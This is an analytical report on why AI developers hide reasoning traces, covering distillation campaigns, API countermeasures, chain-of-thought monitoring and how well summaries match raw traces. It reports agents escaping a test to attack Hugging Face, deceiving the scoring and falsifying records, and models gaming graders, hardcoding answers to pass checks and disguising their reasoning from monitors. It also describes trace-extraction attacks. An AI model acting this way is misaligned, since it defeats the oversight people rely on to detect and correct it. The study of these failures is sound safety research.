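*Making AI's Thinking More Transparent*, from Asimov's Addendum, recounts OpenAI's accusation that DeepSeek distilled its models to create R1. DeepSeek could not have downloaded o1's reasoning traces through OpenAI's API, which never returned them. In supplementary material to their 2025 paper, Guo and colleagues wrote that DeepSeek had not intentionally included text generated by OpenAI's models in the late stage of the base model's training. They acknowledged that the web pages they collected contained many answers written by those models.

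OpenAI repeated the charge in a letter to a US House committee on 12 February 2026. It accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American models, as quoted in Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. OpenAI also told the committee that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security, an online law and policy journal.

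In the same month, Google's Threat Intelligence Group described a campaign that used more than 100,000 prompts to try to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning. Google said it had noticed the campaign in real time and protected the traces. It attributed such attempts to private companies and researchers around the world but did not name them.

The most detailed account is Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026). Anthropic alleges that three Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

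| Company | Exchanges, by Anthropic's count | What Anthropic says the company wanted |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Programming and tool use |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, programming, data analysis and computer vision, and later Claude's reasoning traces |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers and politically acceptable replies to sensitive questions |

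Anthropic linked the accounts to the companies through internet addresses, data attached to the requests and, in some cases, information from other firms. It says some request data matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

None of the three labs had replied to a request for comment when Fox News published *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*. Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*, and China's government rejects the allegations.

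The allegations continued through the autumn. IBTimes UK reports that on 30 September OpenAI said it had disrupted a campaign to extract hidden reasoning that involved more than 15,000 users, and attributed a core group to people linked to Moonshot. In October, Anthropic accused Z.ai of trying to distil Claude while developing GLM-5.3. Z.ai did not immediately respond, according to *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. By November, OpenAI was acting against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts every week.

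All of these counts come from the accusers. Toner (2026), a policy researcher, carefully described the 16 million exchanges to a US Senate committee as ones that Anthropic "judged to be distillation attempts". She also described the breach as contractual, a violation of the companies' terms of service. The number of exchanges is a poor measure of how much the copiers gained. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Fox News that the gains were "substantial", but the company could not measure them precisely.

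Training on competitors' output is also common in the industry. *The distillation panic*, a post in the Interconnects newsletter, estimates that most startups and research groups with fewer resources than Elon Musk's company xAI have distilled something from Claude, GPT or Gemini. The post objects only to efforts to get text that a developer chose not to reveal.

The companies believed copying was happening and changed their products because of it. That is enough to judge how far distillation explains hidden traces, whether or not each allegation is true.

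### Preserved thinking

Anthropic, for example, already refused some requests for Claude's reasoning, and at the end of August 2026 it began to restrict what customers can do with the encrypted copy. Its help article *Preserved thinking* explains that the API now checks whether a block of reasoning comes back with the same conversation that produced it. The conversation includes the system prompt (the standing instructions at the top), the list of tools and every earlier message. If any of these has changed, the API returns an error. A programmer can choose to have the affected reasoning removed instead, and Claude then continues without it.

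Anthropic acknowledges customers have legitimate reasons to edit earlier messages, but says such edits are also common in distillation campaigns. It started with new accounts, where it sees the most abuse.

A second restriction, on some models, lets only the account that created a reasoning block, or one linked to it, use the reasoning inside. If another account sends the block, the API removes the reasoning without returning an error. Anthropic says this makes it harder for distillers to move collected transcripts to new accounts after a ban. It also gives a privacy reason, since encrypted reasoning can contain private information that someone sharing a transcript wouldn't notice.

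| Model | Check on edits, accounts created from 31 August 2026 | Check on edits, older accounts | Reasoning tied to the account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 | Yes | No | No |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The check on edits can break software that has nothing to do with copying. For example, a program might put the current time in its system prompt. At 10:01, Claude reasons about a bug and asks for a file. At 10:02, the program returns the file with a system prompt that contains the new time. The reasoning no longer matches the conversation, so the request fails, even if the program sends it again.

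Anthropic's guide for programmers, titled *Preserved thinking* like the help article, lists other common habits that cause the problem. Some programs add a reminder to each request and delete it from the next one. Some change the list of tools partway through, for instance after a user logs in. Others link to an image, such as the latest screenshot, that changes before the next request. Many shorten long conversations by summarising the oldest messages and keeping the recent ones, along with reasoning Claude wrote while the old messages were still there.

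Anthropic offers a replacement for most of these. Programmers can add new instructions at the end of the conversation instead of rewriting the old ones, and they can let Anthropic's server shorten the conversation. They can also replace the whole history with one summary, which leaves no old reasoning to check. But someone still has to find the fault and rewrite the software. Removing the reasoning is quicker, though Anthropic recommends it only as a stopgap because it can greatly increase the number of output tokens, which customers pay for.

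These drawbacks may have slowed the change. In early September, Anthropic wrote that it would enforce the check for all users on models after Fable 5.1. But it still exempted older accounts on Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, and ended the exemption only with Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that the company's new methods together cut the data distillers collect by around 90 to 99%. These methods include classifiers that detect extraction attempts, with a reported false positive rate below 0.1%. If that rate applies to individual requests, the classifiers could wrongly block up to 1,000 of every million legitimate ones. Anthropic can count only the extraction it detects, so the true reduction could be smaller.

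OpenAI reports a similar improvement for the checks and classifiers in GPT-6.2 Astra. In its internal tests, automated attackers recovered reasoning from an earlier request 54.0% of the time with GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time with GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning from the current request, the rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%.

### Does the record fit?

If fear of copying determines what developers disclose, those with the strongest models should hide their reasoning traces and those catching up should show them. Developers should also hide more after rivals succeed in copying.

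In late 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic fit this pattern. Copiers also seem to target the strongest models they can reach. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, mentions only one case of misuse involving the company's most capable models, and that case was distillation.

The risk of distillation explains early 2025 less well, because Anthropic with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Google with Gemini 2.5 Pro both showed reasoning that was worth protecting. Asimov's Addendum points out that R1's visible trace was very popular and put pressure on Western developers to show theirs. This is plausible, but it means competition can explain showing a trace as well as hiding it. Such an explanation is of little use unless it also predicts when a developer will switch. The natural prediction is that a company will hide its traces once it sees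 copying as a serious threat to its lead. Anthropic did not mention distillation among the drawbacks of visible reasoning in February 2025, so it may not yet have seen copying as a serious threat.

Companies that are catching up mostly show their traces. Alibaba's closed Qwen models are the best evidence, because developers that publish their weights, such as DeepSeek and Moonshot, have little reason to hide traces anyway. xAI, a newcomer, is an exception. When it launched Grok 3 in February 2025, Musk said the app obscured some of the model's thoughts to prevent copying.

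Showing traces can help these companies' competitors too. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* cites a South China Morning Post report that the American startup Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, among other models, to generate early training data for its own model. If the competitive explanation is right, Moonshot or DeepSeek would start to hide its best models' reasoning if it took the lead, but neither has yet faced that choice.

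The timing of the restrictions is stronger evidence. Google removed Gemini's raw thoughts from the API within days of R1's release. Muennighoff and colleagues published s1 on 31 January 2025, after the removal, so it can't have been the cause. But s1 showed how much training on 1,000 of those thoughts could improve another model, and Google ended the remaining access in AI Studio less than four months later.

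The order of events is clearer in 2026. Anthropic reported the three campaigns in February and introduced preserved thinking in August. OpenAI reported a campaign in September and added its own checks with GPT-6.2 in November. According to IBTimes UK, The Information reported, citing anonymous sources, that DeepSeek and Moonshot had turned to GPT-6 Astra because Anthropic's new defences made Claude harder to copy. Nobody has verified this independently, but it would explain why OpenAI followed Anthropic so quickly.

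OpenAI's behaviour in 2024 and early 2025 does not follow the same order. It hid o1's reasoning before any rival had copied it, possibly as a precaution, and made its summaries more detailed after R1 came out.

The 2026 restrictions also had commercial drawbacks for the companies. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports that Anthropic turned away significant revenue and trillions of tokens of traffic from distillers. Anthropic also made honest customers rewrite their software. A company that hid traces only to make its product tidier would have no reason to do either.

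OpenAI and Anthropic both argue that a copied model can gain skills in areas such as cyber attacks without the original's safeguards. But a company worried about losing business would restrict the same text as one worried about safety, so the restrictions alone don't show which concern led to them.

### What hiding cannot prevent

Rivals can certainly learn a lot from a model without seeing its reasoning traces, and if they could learn just as much that way, hiding the traces would be a poor defence. MiniMax accounts for about four fifths of the exchanges in Anthropic's February report, and Anthropic says MiniMax's campaign targeted programming and tool use, where much of the useful output is visible to the customer. In its letter to Congress, OpenAI wrote that Chinese developers had moved beyond extracting reasoning to more complex methods that combine generated data, large-scale cleaning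 and further training. OpenAI's study found that, in some conditions, a student model trained on summaries beat one trained on full traces.

Copiers can also use the many open traces from R1 and other models. Muennighoff and colleagues later replaced the Gemini traces in their 1,000 examples with traces from R1 and got a better model. So anyone who only wants to teach a model to reason at length doesn't need traces from Claude, Gemini or GPT.

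A rival cannot learn from the open traces whatever the leading models do better than the open ones. Protecting that advantage is a narrower benefit than keeping reasoning itself secret, but it could still be worth a great deal to a company whose lead is measured in months. It is a weaker explanation for the restrictions on smaller models. Anthropic applies the same restrictions to Haiku 5.5, from its smallest model line, although a rival would presumably gain less from Haiku's reasoning than from Fable's. Anthropic may find it easier to have one policy for all its models.

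A developer worried only about copying might also keep the trace visible but make it less useful for training. Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, propose a way to do this. A language model normally picks each token at random, according to the probabilities that it gives to the candidates. Their method changes those probabilities to favour tokens that would harm a student. It scores each candidate token x by

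score(x) = log p(x) / τ + λ Δ(x)

where p(x) is the teacher's own probability and τ is the temperature, which controls how random the choice is. Δ(x) estimates how much worse a stand-in student model would perform on a chosen set of problems after training on that token. The developer sets λ, which controls how strongly this estimate counts. The chance of picking a token is proportional to e raised to its score.

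Suppose the teacher gives "So" a probability of 50%, "Then" 45% and all other tokens 5%, with τ set to 1. If λΔ is 1 for "Then" and 0 for everything else, the chance of "Then" rises to about 69% and that of "So" falls to about 28%. Either word would suit the reader, but over thousands of tokens these small changes add up to a trace that makes poor training data for a student.

Savani and colleagues tested the method on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and MATH. Students trained on the altered traces did significantly worse than students trained on ordinarily sampled traces, even when the teacher was equally accurate under both methods. Other researchers use a second model to rewrite the finished trace so that it still makes sense to a person but is harder for another model to learn from.

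These methods have drawbacks. The developer has to guess what kind of student model the copier will train, and the copier might clean or rewrite the traces before using them. Stronger protection can also make the teacher model less accurate. Readers also get text that the developer has deliberately distorted, which weakens the case for showing the trace at all.

In February 2026, Anthropic said it was developing safeguards within its models to make their output less useful for distillation without making it worse for customers. However, it has not used this approach to make Claude's raw reasoning visible again.

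## How much do safety arguments explain?

OpenAI and Anthropic have also defended hiding traces on safety grounds. The four arguments support different policies, and none justifies hiding a trace from everyone outside the company. Together they explain fairly well why a chat app shows a summary, but not why programmers can't get the raw trace on request.

| Argument | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
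| Monitoring | A trace reveals misconduct only if the developer has not trained it to look good. An untrained trace is unfit to publish, and publishing it would create pressure to train it. | The developer should keep the trace private. |
| Harmful content | A trace may contain dangerous or offensive material that the answer leaves out. The developer cannot reliably remove it. | People who might misuse the material, or be upset by it, should not get the trace. |
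| False trust | A trace may not show what determined the answer. Readers will believe it anyway. | Showing the trace misleads people. |
| Legibility | Newer models write traces that are hard to read. Readers gain little from text they cannot follow. | Users are better off with a summary. |

### Why developers want to leave traces untrained

A monitor is a program, often another language model, that reads a model's trace and flags signs of misconduct. How well this works depends on the trace's monitorability. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict "properties of interest about an agent's behavior", such as deception.

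*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons to expect a trace to reveal misconduct. The position paper's 41 authors include staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The first reason is that a model may be unable to do a hard task without writing down its working. Nearly all leading models are transformers, networks that process each token through a series of layers. Information can get from a later layer back to an earlier one only through the tokens the model writes, so a long enough chain of reasoning has to pass through the text. The second reason is that models often write down their plans even when they don't need to, and researchers have found traces with phrases such as "Let's hack" and "Let's sabotage".

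Neither reason is much help if training rewards innocent-looking traces. Suppose that a model has to make a program pass its tests. An honest repair works in 20% of attempts, while secretly editing the tests always works. Passing earns 1 point, and the developer deducts 1 point if the trace mentions editing the tests. The average rewards are then:

- honest repair: 0.2 × 1 = 0.2
- editing the tests and writing about it in the trace: 1 − 1 = 0
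- editing the tests without writing about it: 1

Penalising a model when a monitor finds cheating in its reasoning trace is meant to stop the cheating, but it teaches the model to leave the cheating out of the trace, so the monitor no longer finds it.

OpenAI says its earlier experiments showed that this can happen, and it has a policy against grading traces during reinforcement learning. Training can also change a trace indirectly. Korbak and colleagues explain that the same weights usually produce both the trace and the answer, so training the answer to please people may make the trace more pleasing too.

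Keeping reasoning traces out of grading has proved difficult. In 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally graded them while training several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. A new automated system found the mistake. OpenAI saw no clear loss of monitorability but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

The safety organisation Redwood Research reviewed a draft of this disclosure. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* reports that the faulty graders scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's attempts at training tasks. The reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI and thought the company's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the accident would otherwise have caused.

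The remaining concern is that the accident may have suppressed rare but important remarks. Suppose the model mentioned a desire for power in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader marked down only those. That is 15 in every million attempts overall (the review's figure is ten times higher, apparently an arithmetic error). Frontier training is so extensive that even this might teach the model to stop mentioning such desires, without changing its general monitorability score. The reviewer estimated a roughly 3% chance that the accident had suppressed remarks of this kind.

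According to the review, Anthropic mistakenly let graders see the trace in 8% of reinforcement learning episodes for three Claude models, including Opus 4.6. Anthropic later reported in the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that technical errors had again exposed traces in a small fraction of episodes.

OpenAI and Anthropic were already withholding the raw traces of all these models from ordinary customers. Withholding the traces therefore did not protect them from being trained, which is supposed to be the point of the monitoring argument.

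The argument also fits OpenAI better than Anthropic. OpenAI calls preserving monitorability a core goal of its research. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* points out that Anthropic did not rely much on monitorability in its risk report, and so had not made it a top priority.

### Would publication lead developers to clean up traces?

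A developer can publish a model's reasoning trace without having trained the trace itself. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss and asked app makers to filter the traces before showing them to chat users. The monitoring argument for hiding traces therefore depends on the claim that publishing them would pressure developers to train them.

That claim is plausible. If screenshots of an offensive trace spread online, a developer's quickest remedy might be to reward politer reasoning. Korbak and colleagues considered recommending visible traces, because users could spot and report problems. But they warned that this "could backfire", since legal and reputational risks might push developers to make the reasoning look safe, and they made no recommendation either way. Their neutrality is informative, because many of them worked for companies that hide traces and could have used the paper to defend the practice.

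DeepSeek-R1 is the closest thing to a real case, because DeepSeek shaped its traces for readers. But DeepSeek did this to make the text readable, not to remove embarrassing content, and did it before the public had seen any of R1's traces.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and gpt-oss count against the claim, since their developers deliberately left the published reasoning unpolished. Anthropic later stopped publishing the raw traces of its new models, which is another way for a company to deal with text it doesn't want the public to see.

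No developer is known to have trained a published trace to hide misconduct or avoid embarrassment. This is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, since a company would have little reason to announce it and outsiders would find it hard to detect. But the pressure to train traces this way, which is offered as a reason for hiding them, is still a prediction.

In February 2025, Anthropic raised the related worry that a model might hide its thoughts if it learned that people would see them. It has since described a similar, small-scale case. In a faulty test, several copies of Mythos 5 working on mathematics problems shared the same files and began to shut down each other's programs. Some copies wrongly concluded that a keyword filter was reading their reasoning and causing the shutdowns, and decided to use a "disguised vocabulary".

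Those copies wrote their traces for a monitor, so hiding the traces from customers would not have helped. Any developer that monitors traces has to accept this risk.

The monitoring argument therefore supports, at most, hiding traces from the general public, whose complaints might create the pressure. Programmers could also leak an embarrassing trace, but OpenAI accepts that risk with gpt-oss. The same argument supports showing traces to outside evaluators, who need the unedited text for the same reason the developer does.

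### Harmful content and the limits of filters

A trace could contain harmful material, but the leading companies don't seem to have published how often this happens. OpenAI reported rates for o1's summaries, not for its raw traces.

In July 2026, during a test of hacking skills, OpenAI's agents broke out of their intended limits and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, describes traces in which agents worked out how to join the attack, deceive the test's scoring system and falsify their own records (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). Publishing all those traces would have given other attackers a detailed account of a real intrusion.

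A filter might not withhold such material quickly enough. Anthropic reports that in one test, Fable 5's safety classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts to write attacks on a browser component, but only after an average of 27 turns. If Anthropic showed the reasoning trace until a classifier flagged the attempt, an attacker could read a good deal of it first.

But the attacker would also receive the model's ordinary output from those turns, so it is unclear how much danger the trace adds. It might add a lot if the trace included failed approaches and why they failed, but little if the model was already producing working code.

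This argument supports withholding traces on dangerous subjects from the public, and perhaps delaying them while a filter checks the whole text. It does not support withholding the trace of a model computing a greatest common divisor, or withholding traces from evaluators with secure systems, who often have to handle dangerous material anyway.

### Traces that leave things out

Researchers have good evidence that traces can omit what influenced the answer. For Mythos 5, Anthropic examined the model's activations, the numbers inside the network as it works, for signs of thoughts missing from the trace. The model sometimes appeared to consider how a grader would score it, but almost never wrote this down. In other cases it stopped a task early, apparently because of something like fatigue or concern about running out of tokens, without mentioning either. It sometimes made up the contents of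 a missing file or other input while its activations suggested it knew it was doing so.

Reading activations is uncertain, so any one of these interpretations could be wrong. But they are consistent with the doubts Anthropic expressed when it first published Claude's reasoning.

A trace can become unfaithful even if nobody grades it. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), compared two training runs in which models learned to cheat at programming tasks despite instructions not to. One run used a KL penalty, which discourages a model from moving far from its original word probabilities. The model from that run cheated without saying so in its reasoning, while the other model's reasoning was faithful. The penalty may have discouraged the admission because the original model would rarely have written an open plan to cheat. This was a small follow-up study,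 and two runs are too few to establish the cause.

The argument's other premise, that readers will believe a trace regardless, has much less support. The developers who protested when Google withdrew Gemini's raw thoughts had mostly used them to find mistakes, so they weren't trusting them blindly. Less experienced users may be more easily misled, and a short warning would reduce that risk.

An incomplete trace can also be useful. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 once got around a network restriction by disguising where its requests were going. It wrote in its reasoning that this "could be considered evading the environment's security controls". Someone supervising the model could act on that sentence without knowing everything else that affected its decision.

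The risk that people will trust a trace too much doesn't justify hiding it from anyone, because a summary leaves out whatever the trace leaves out. The summary is also usually neater, so people might trust it more than the original.

### Denser reasoning and weaker monitoring

At least some newer traces are harder to read. Anthropic says Mythos 5's reasoning is somewhat denser than that of earlier models, with more jargon and clipped phrasing, and is on rare occasions almost completely illegible. The worst examples come from long attempts at a few training tasks. In one, the model plans moves in a card game using strings of card symbols, arrows, hyphens and skull emojis, along with the German word "verdammt" ("damn"). The model typically returned to ordinary language shortly before using a tool or replying to a person.

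A trace that is hard for people to read may still be useful to a monitor. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 mathematics and physics problems with only a few known solutions, and a second model checked whether the trace contained one of those solutions. On this test, Mythos 5 was about as monitorable as other recent Claude models.

Mythos 5 did worse on controllability, a model's ability to follow instructions about what its reasoning may contain, such as a ban on a certain word. High controllability is a bad sign because a model could use the same ability to keep incriminating thoughts out of its trace. AISI found that Mythos 5 followed such instructions 64% of the time, compared with 78% for Mythos Preview and 30% for Opus 4.8.

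AISI also tested whether Mythos 5 could complete a harmful side task without detection, and concluded that it would be harder to monitor than Anthropic's other models. Anthropic agreed that it was probably harder to monitor than recent Opus models, but found in its own tests that it was no harder to monitor than Mythos Preview, and possibly slightly easier. AISI and Anthropic used different tasks and monitors, which probably explains the disagreement.

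OpenAI became less optimistic within a year. In December 2025, it reported that reinforcement learning at the scale it then used did not appear to reduce monitorability meaningfully. In March 2026, it described models' difficulty in controlling their reasoning as reassuring for safety. On 3 September, it released GPT-6 Astra and said in its *Safety overview* (2026) that the model's monitorability "has decreased" relative to GPT-5.6 Sol. The model's system card calls the decrease "substantial", according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

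Astra is better than Sol at controlling its reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. Forkast, a trade news site, reports that controllability rose from 16.1% to 60.9%. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately do badly on tests without being caught and sometimes carried out sabotage tasks undetected.

OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI saw no evidence of secret messages in ordinary-looking text, and Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol. But the system card, as quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, also reports lower monitorability on OpenAI's standard evaluations, which it ran both with and without an incentive to evade the monitor.

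Astra's design may be partly responsible. It is a looped transformer, which can pass information through the same layers several times before producing a token, so it can do more of its reasoning without text. Korbak and colleagues had warned about designs with this effect. The experts in Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) worried mainly that other companies would copy the technique and take it further, not that it had necessarily made Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who co-wrote the position paper, urged OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability.

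All this came too late to explain the original decisions, which date from 2024 and 2025. Illegible traces could be a reason to keep showing summaries by default, but not to withhold the raw text from programmers, who can ask another model to interpret it.

The monitoring argument for hiding reasoning also weakens as traces reveal less about misconduct, because developers then lose less by publishing them. OpenAI still wants to protect the monitorability that remains, but it has concluded that it also needs ways to audit models without reading their reasoning.

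### Which outsiders have read raw traces

Anthropic counts readers outside the company as a safeguard, though a weak one. In the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 system card, Anthropic considers the risk that a model might undermine research at another AI company or decisions in a government. It expects that users would probably notice, partly through "visible extended thinking text". But customers never receive Fable 5's raw trace, so those users would have to notice the problem in a summary or in the model's actions.

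Evaluators sometimes see more of a model's reasoning than users do. Apollo Research had to test o1 without its reasoning traces in 2024, but AISI had full access to the reasoning of a pre-release version of Mythos 5. The Mythos 5 system card includes AISI's findings, including critical ones. AISI did not have enough time to draw conclusions from its tests of whether the model would cheat at impossible tasks.

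OpenAI has published some of its monitorability tests for other developers and researchers to use, and has added results to older models' system cards. A position paper had recommended that developers report such results. The tests require the raw trace, so outsiders can run them on gpt-oss or DeepSeek's models but would need special access to run them on Astra.

The most detailed account of special access comes from the Hugging Face investigation. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, spent six days in total at OpenAI's premises in July and August 2026. They read or analysed about 1,300 transcripts with raw traces, which OpenAI attested were unredacted, and interviewed nine researchers. METR took no payment, but OpenAI provided about $400,000 of free model use because the transcripts were too long for three people to read.

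OpenAI set limits on the work, as METR explains:

- The investigation covered seven agreed questions. How training had produced the behaviour was outside its scope, as was the quality of OpenAI's own investigation.
- The investigators could not run the unreleased model that accounted for about 95% of the agents involved.
- OpenAI chose the first set of about 285 transcripts. It provided a much larger set after METR pointed out that the data was incomplete.
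- OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from a general description of the terms.
- The report could quote at most thirty passages of raw reasoning. METR's private report to OpenAI had over a hundred, and the investigators paraphrased some of the others for publication.

METR said that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions, except where the report noted it. It praised the company's openness and called the exercise an excellent precedent. It also admitted that it had made some editing decisions partly because it didn't want to discourage companies from inviting investigators, but it stood by its conclusions.

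A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* called the terms "extremely restrictive" and wanted access like that of the US agency that investigates transport accidents. METR also wants more access and has asked for outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

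The limit on quotations is also evidence of OpenAI's motives. OpenAI let three outsiders read unredacted traces of a real cyber attack, so it did not consider the content too dangerous for any outsider to see. METR says OpenAI set the limit of thirty passages "for IP reasons" (to protect its intellectual property). Even a hundred short quotations would be almost useless for training a rival model. OpenAI may have feared that quotations would reveal something about how it trains its models, since it also removed part of one agent's name and details about the length of the transcripts for IP reasons.

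## What do users gain and lose when they get a summary?

A summary is easier to read than a raw trace, and an empty reasoning field lets the answer arrive sooner. A developer could provide both benefits and still give the raw text to users who ask for it. Without that text, users lose details that help them find mistakes, check bills, repeat research and move work to another provider. Outsiders rarely have the raw trace, so they can't easily tell how much a summary leaves out.

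### What users gain

Armin Ronacher writes in *What Is Reasoning* that open-weight models' raw traces can be long and confusing. He thinks this is probably a good reason to keep them separate from what users normally see, but he still regrets that other developers hide theirs.

A small experiment in *ReTrace* (2025) supports him. Participants studied a model's reasoning as raw text or in one of two visual layouts, then estimated how much of it the model had spent checking its work. The median estimate was wrong by 14.6 percentage points with the raw text and by 0.3 with either layout. But participants could read the raw steps in every format, so the experiment supports presenting traces better, not withholding them.

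Omitting the reasoning saves time, but presumably only the time it takes to deliver the text. The model still has to finish reasoning before it answers, even when Anthropic returns the reasoning field empty. This is a good reason to let customers choose whether to receive the reasoning, since they know best whether anyone will read it.

Whether a developer needs to hide a trace to protect private information and hidden instructions depends on who will read it. An API customer usually wrote the system prompt and supplied the data, so a trace that repeats them reveals nothing new to that customer. The danger is that the customer's app will show the trace to its own users, as in OpenAI's gpt-oss example, where the trace revealed a secret rule. The customer can avoid this by displaying a summary or nothing. In ChatGPT or the Gemini app, the developer writes the instructions and hides them from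 the user, so it needs to withhold the trace or at least filter it.

Unreadable reasoning can also harm privacy. Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026), in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, describe a security flaw that let them recover encrypted reasoning from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. They decoded 315,320 blocks of reasoning from session records that people had published online. After removing duplicates and test data, they found 704 sensitive items, from passwords to file locations. Of these, 64 appeared only in the reasoning, including 11 API keys (codes that give a program access to a paid service). Some of the people who published the records may have removed sensitive details from the text they could see, but they could not check the encrypted reasoning.

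### What the summaries drop or change

The same flaw let researchers compare the companies' summaries with the reasoning behind them. Panfilov and colleagues found that, on a set of programming problems, Claude's summaries were about a fifth as long as the hidden traces.

They then compared the content on problems from the 2025 AIME mathematics competition, keeping only the cases in which the recovered text was within 5% of the length the API had reported. This left 18 traces from Claude Opus 4.8 and 15 from GPT-5.6 Sol. They used language models to look for discrepancies and also read all 33 pairs themselves.

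In one problem, Opus 4.8 had to find the area of a region. Its trace opens with the final answer, then starts to work through the problem and mentions a half-remembered area, 225√3/2, followed by a question mark and "Let me recall". The model drops this guess and calculates the correct area, 507√3. The summary states that the region "has area 225" and gives 507√3 two sentences later. It omits the question mark and part of the number, so a reader can't tell that the first value was an abandoned guess.

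Changing a single phrase can also mislead readers. In nine of the 18 Opus traces, the model states the answer before deriving it, and eight of the summaries show this just as clearly. The ninth trace gives the answer and continues "Let me verify by computing", while its summary continues "Let me set up coordinates". The calculation that follows is the same, but the original phrase shows that the model was checking an answer it already had, perhaps one it remembered, since the problems had been public for over a year. Someone who wanted to know whether Opus could solve the problem would draw the wrong conclusion from the summary.

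The worst example comes from GPT-5.6 Sol. The task was to find the probability that a certain letter appears in the last of six randomly formed words. In its trace, the model counts 1,920 favourable arrangements out of 10,395 and simplifies the fraction to 128/693. The summary, which closes with "Let's dive into this task!", contains no mathematics. It covers only the end of the trace, where the model considers how to format its answer.

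These examples were selected from 33 traces on one kind of task, and Panfilov and colleagues do not estimate how often summaries mislead. They also cannot guarantee that the recovered text is exact. Still, the examples show that a summary can turn a guess into a statement of fact, which is worse than leaving something out. Anthropic says summarising preserves the key ideas of Claude's reasoning but gives no measurement to support this.

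Few other comparisons exist because outsiders need both the summary and the full trace, and the companies provide only the summary. Asimov's Addendum pointed out early on that third parties had few tools for checking whether a summary was faithful to the full trace. Researchers can summarise the open traces of DeepSeek or gpt-oss, but that tests their own summariser rather than OpenAI's or Anthropic's. The companies have both texts and could run the comparison on millions of traces.

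### Finding a misread instruction

Developers who protested when Google withdrew Gemini's raw thoughts had often used them to see where the model misunderstood a request. Whether a summary can replace them for this purpose depends on which parts of the reasoning it keeps.

Suppose that in November 2026 a user asks for sales "since last March", and the trace includes "March 2025 or 2026? Probably 2026." If the summary is "I'm selecting sales since March 2026", the user can see the choice and correct it, but can't see that the model was unsure. If the summary is "I'm selecting the sales by date", the user can't tell which year the model chose. Panfilov and colleagues' examples suggest that both kinds of summary occur.

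Summaries can probably reveal a model's large misunderstandings. In *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize went through 160 recorded attempts at unfamiliar puzzle games, along with the models' reasoning, to find out where the models went wrong. OpenAI and Anthropic do not return raw reasoning from these models through their APIs, so ARC Prize was probably reading summaries, unless it had special access.

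But a trace may contain plans that a summariser could easily leave out. In one recovered trace, GPT-5.2 was working on a user's request for a program that factors 15 with a simulated quantum circuit. The model considered returning 3 and 5 whatever the circuit did, then planned to try using the circuit's results and return 3 and 5 only if that failed. A careful user might notice this fallback in the finished code, but the trace also shows that the model planned it to make sure the program passed a check.

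### Checking the bill

Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, a guide to controlling how much Claude reasons, includes a sample record of one request. Claude produced 348 output tokens, of which 312 were reasoning. In September 2026, The Next Web gave the price of Claude Opus 5.5 as $20 per million output tokens. At that rate, the output costs:

- reasoning: 312 × $20 / 1,000,000 = $0.00624
- everything else: 36 × $20 / 1,000,000 = $0.00072
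- total: $0.00696

About 90% of the output charge is therefore for text the customer cannot read in full. A company that made a million such requests would pay $6,960 for output, including $6,240 for reasoning.

Anthropic charges the same whether the customer receives a summary or an empty field, and it does not charge for writing the summary. If the reasoning stays in the conversation, the customer pays for it again as input on later requests.

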